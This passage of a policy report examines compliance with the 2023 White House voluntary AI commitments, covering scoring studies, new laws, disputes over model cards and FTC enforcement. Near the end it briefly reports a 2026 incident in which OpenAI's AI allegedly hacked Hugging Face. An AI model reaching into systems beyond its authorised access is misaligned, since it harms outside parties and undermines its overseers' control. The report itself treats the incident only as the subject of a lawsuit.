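Heikkilä's verdicts for MIT Technology Review drew on replies from every July signatory except Inflection, so the fairest comparison uses the same six companies. The averages in the table are new calculations from the scores that Wang and colleagues published, because the study doesn't report averages by commitment for these six.

| Commitment | Heikkilä's verdict, July 2024 | Average score of the same six companies, end of 2024 |
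|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Good | 67% |
| 2. Information sharing | More work needed | 83% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Good | 44% |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | More work needed | 75% |
| 5. Labelling of AI content | Good | 100% |
| 6. Public reporting | More work needed | 81% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | 75% |
| 8. Society's challenges | Very good | 50% |

Commitments 3 and 8, which the magazine praised, have the two lowest scores. The three commitments on which it wanted more work all score 75% or higher. The five months between the assessments are too short to explain such a reversal.

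The two assessments of weight security probably differ because they used different kinds of evidence. Heikkilä could take into account a company's assurance that it guards its models well, even if the company hadn't published how. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public documents that described protections for the weights themselves. Meta had published its intention to detect insider threats, but the researchers gave it zero because it offered no evidence that it had acted on this intention.

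For information sharing, the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Every signatory earned a point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The six companies earned two more through membership of the Frontier Model Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Each of the six therefore scored at least 75% without having to show that it had passed on any warnings. Only the indicator on sharing with government required more, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through agreements that gave the US institute access to their models. The 83% average is therefore a better measure of membership than of sharing, and it gives little reason to reject the magazine's harsher verdict.

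Scores for public reporting are high for a similar reason. The seven indicators measure whether a company published certain kinds of information about its flagship model, and companies lose no points for publishing it months after the launch. The score on commitment 8 is low partly because no company met the demanding criterion on educating citizens. Without it, the six companies would average 75% instead of 50%.

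Wang and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their findings "largely agree" with Heikkilä's and differ mainly in depth and specificity. The two assessments do share the broad conclusion that companies had taken some real steps and that the public could see too little of what they had done. They also agree on outside reporting of flaws if one looks at all sixteen companies, half of which scored zero. But they reach different verdicts on several individual commitments. They were also not fully independent, since Bommasani commented on the magazine's findings before co-writing the study, and the study's acknowledgements thank Heikkilä for discussions.

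### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments, including that each promise specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Much of their difficulty in scoring the companies came from promises that specified neither, which left them to decide, for example, how much red-teaming is enough.

They also want governments to match promises to a company's business or place in the AI supply chain. Asking every signatory to protect frontier model weights made little sense because some of them largely did not develop models. The researchers point to the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different kinds of platforms.

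Finally, they recommend that commitments let the public check what companies have done. For instance, six months after signing, a company might publish a report that lists its actions under each promise and explains what it changed as a result. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its voluntary commitments to its actions, but they note that the page doesn't prove the company kept those commitments.

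The researchers had reason to be careful about companies' own accounts. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond public disclosures. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. A standard report would make such claims easier to find and compare, but it would not ensure that they were true, and the researchers did not propose an auditor or regulator to check them.

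## Are the commitments still in force, and can anyone enforce them?

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. The commitments did not depend on the order because the companies had made them in their own names. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were "not undone" when Trump revoked the order. No signatory is known to have publicly withdrawn since.

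Several technology companies confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments hadn't changed, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The same article covers the episode closest to a withdrawal. In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, the web page where it tracks its voluntary pledges. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote.

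The page's history supports Clark. In November 2024 Anthropic listed the commitments fourth among eight voluntary pledges, and by 28 August 2025 it had restored them to the same place. Anthropic labels most groups of actions on the page with the pledges they relate to, such as the G7 code of conduct or the commitments it made in Seoul, but it doesn't link any action to the 2023 White House commitments in either version or in its July 2026 update. Readers therefore can't use the page, which Wang and colleagues praised, to find out what Anthropic did to keep those commitments.

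### New agreements under Trump

The Trump administration set up its own voluntary scheme through an executive order signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release, The Next Web reported. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The order also creates a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and provides for classified benchmarking of models, according to the summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a partnership with innovators that does not "stifle them".

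The scheme overlaps with commitment 1, on outside testing, and commitment 2, on sharing information with governments. It is more precise than either because it specifies a number of days, but companies remain free to ignore it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "hastily dismantled" something similar in its first year (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026).

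A second agreement looks much more like the 2023 commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems.

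The accord provides for auditors, which the 2023 text does not, and it covers xAI, which never signed the earlier commitments. But eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, are not part of it, and none of the reported terms covers labelling AI content, paying outsiders to find flaws or publishing reports on new models. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may learn no more than before.

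Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and proposed a committee of about ten people to watch over it. He also said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. Reactions divided much as they had in 2023. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord in many ways a positive step that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,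 called the accord "a start", as the Biden White House had said of its own commitments in 2023.

The accord's reported terms do not cancel the 2023 commitments, and a company could easily keep both sets of promises. Because the accord is voluntary, it also does not count as the "regulations" that would end the earlier commitments. It says only that it "may make sense" to codify the steps in law over time.

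### Have new laws replaced the commitments?

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Three laws now cover some of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of the 15 days California generally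 allows.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| Commitment | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
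| 1. Red-teaming | Partly: developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including any use of outside testers | Yes, for models with systemic risk, which providers must test adversarially |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly: serious incidents go to the state | Partly: serious incidents go to regulators |
| 3. Security of model weights | Yes, for large developers, through the published framework | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
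| 4. Outside reports of flaws | No duty to offer rewards | No duty to offer rewards |
| 5. Labelling of AI content | No | Not in the duties for general-purpose models, but a separate article requires marking |
| 6. Public reporting | Largely, though the focus is on catastrophic risk | Partly: most documentation goes to regulators and business customers |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No | No |
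| 8. Society's challenges | No | No |

No law in the table requires a company to run a bug bounty, fund research on societal risks or apply its models to cancer and climate change. None requires developers to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, which was a major aim of commitment 2. The American laws also barely address bias and discrimination, because they define catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or damage of more than $1 billion. The European definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights.

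The laws are stricter than the commitments where the two overlap. A large developer in California must publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, whereas commitment 6 has no deadline. California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well a company follows its own framework.

Whether the commitments have ended depends on how one reads the duration clause. If it applies issue by issue, a company could argue that SB 53 has already replaced commitments 3 and 6 while the rest continue. If it applies to all eight commitments together, no existing law comes close to replacing them. A third reading would count only federal law. It has some support in the introduction to the July text, where the White House describes the commitments as a step towards binding obligations and promises to pursue bipartisan legislation. On that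 reading, all eight remain in force, since Congress is at an impasse over AI and Trump opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. The drafters appointed nobody to choose between these readings, and the administration that received the promises has left office.

The second and third readings fit the text better than the first. The clause refers to the commitments as a group, and it would be odd for a company to drop a promise to the White House because a state had legislated on part of it. Anthropic, at least, does not treat regulation as a reason to abandon voluntary policies in general. It has a framework for complying with SB 53 and other rules, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, even where the policy goes beyond the law.

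### Two disputes over missing model reports

In spring 2025 Google and OpenAI each released a model without the report that critics expected under commitment 6. The basic facts were never in doubt, so the disputes are useful tests of whether the commitment was still in force and whether anyone could enforce it.

Google launched an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and opened it to all users of the Gemini app within days. On 3 April the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had published no model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the site that the release was experimental, that Google had already done safety tests and adversarial red-teaming, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. *Fortune* reported on 9 April that, by not publishing the card, Google appeared to have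 broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits.

Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and before general availability in June. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told TechCrunch that the document was too sparse to show whether Google was keeping its public commitments. That August, a group of British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a different pledge, signed in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments.

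Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably in scope, whether "current" industry frontier means the frontier in July 2023 or the one on the day of release. It was far more powerful than GPT-4, and at launch it took first place on LMArena, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. The commitment applies to "all new significant model public releases", with no exception for experimental ones, and a model that anyone can use in a consumer app is public in any ordinary sense. That undercuts Google's stronger argument, which was that an experimental release didn't yet call for a report. Google still isn't clearly in breach, because the commitment sets no deadline for the report.

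OpenAI's case is harder to judge. It released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing safety tests, but he accepted that, because the commitments were voluntary, each company could decide whether to publish them. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released with a system card. OpenAI also opened a web page with some safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

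The two readings of the scope clause lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-4.1. If the threshold stays where it was in July 2023, GPT-4.1 is in scope because it was clearly more capable than GPT-4, and OpenAI broke commitment 6 unless the release was not "significant". If the threshold moves with the industry, GPT-4.1 is out of scope. OpenAI reported that it solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but Anthropic had already reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

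OpenAI's defence matches the second reading, although the spokesperson's reported reply didn't mention the clause. The defence is tenable, but it would allow a company to release a widely used model slightly weaker than the best on the market and tell the public nothing about its safety. Adler was really objecting to that possibility, which the 2023 text doesn't rule out.

### Disclosure since 2024

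Nobody appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' scoring with evidence from after December 2024. The nearest substitute is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired their method and is run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models and about how they build and distribute them.

The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the edition published in December 2025, a year after the previous one. The researchers had revised the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. They still concluded that earlier progress on transparency had reversed. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

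IBM came first with 95 points, while the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index finished in the middle. The order was reversed in the 2024 checklist, largely because the two measure different things. The commitments don't require companies to disclose their training data or computing power, so a developer can score badly on the index without having broken a promise to the White House. The index is therefore only indirect evidence on commitment 6, but it doesn't support the idea that the commitments started a lasting move towards openness.

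### The Federal Trade Commission

The legal route that commentators most often name for enforcing the commitments is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used since 1983, a practice is deceptive if three things are true:

- A company makes a statement, leaves something out or acts in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
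- The consumers concerned are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has often used this power against businesses that broke their own privacy policies, and against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe. The Privacy Shield cases show that a company can be liable for misrepresenting whether it keeps a promise, even if it made the promise voluntarily.

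They were also much easier cases than one about the AI commitments would be, because a company was either certified under Privacy Shield or it wasn't. To bring a case over commitment 7, the FTC would have to show that a company which promised to "commit generally" to empowering its safety teams had done so little that a reasonable consumer was misled. Under commitment 2, companies only promised to "work toward" sharing information. The FTC would have a better case under commitment 4 against a company with no bounty, contest or prize of any kind, which would plainly have broken it, or under commitment 6 against a company that never published a report on a flagship model. Even then, the FTC would have to show that consumers had seen the promise and that it mattered to them. The companies made the promise to the White House, and many customers had probably never heard of it.

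Later statements may carry more legal risk than the original text, which used words such as "intend". OpenAI claimed in 2024 that it had tested GPT-4o extensively enough to comply, and Clark claimed in 2025 that Anthropic continued to follow the commitments. Both claims presented compliance to the public as a fact rather than an intention, though a regulator would still need to decide what compliance involves.

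The remedies are limited too. For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC generally obtains an order to stop, and it can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks that order. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so they must rely on other laws. For example, Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI alleges a violation of California's computer-crime law over a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked the company Hugging Face.

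EPIC filed a complaint against OpenAI with the FTC in 2024. It mainly concerned the company's collection of data from the web, but also accused it of inadequate testing and risk management. According to Miller, EPIC also argued that OpenAI had not met its reporting commitments under Biden's executive order of October 2023. That order imposed reporting duties and was separate from the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Miller may have confused the two, but the description is not evidence that EPIC based its case on the eight commitments. Trump has since revoked the order, which weakens that part of EPIC's argument.

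The FTC's own investigation is more serious. In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC took these steps even though, as Duball noticed, Trump had left it out in September when he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

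The FTC is conducting the inquiry under its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which it would also need to bring a case about the commitments. But the reported subjects of the inquiry don't include the 2023 commitments, and there is no public evidence that the FTC is relying on them. Its request for documents on safeguards could still produce internal records of testing and security that none of the outside assessors has seen.
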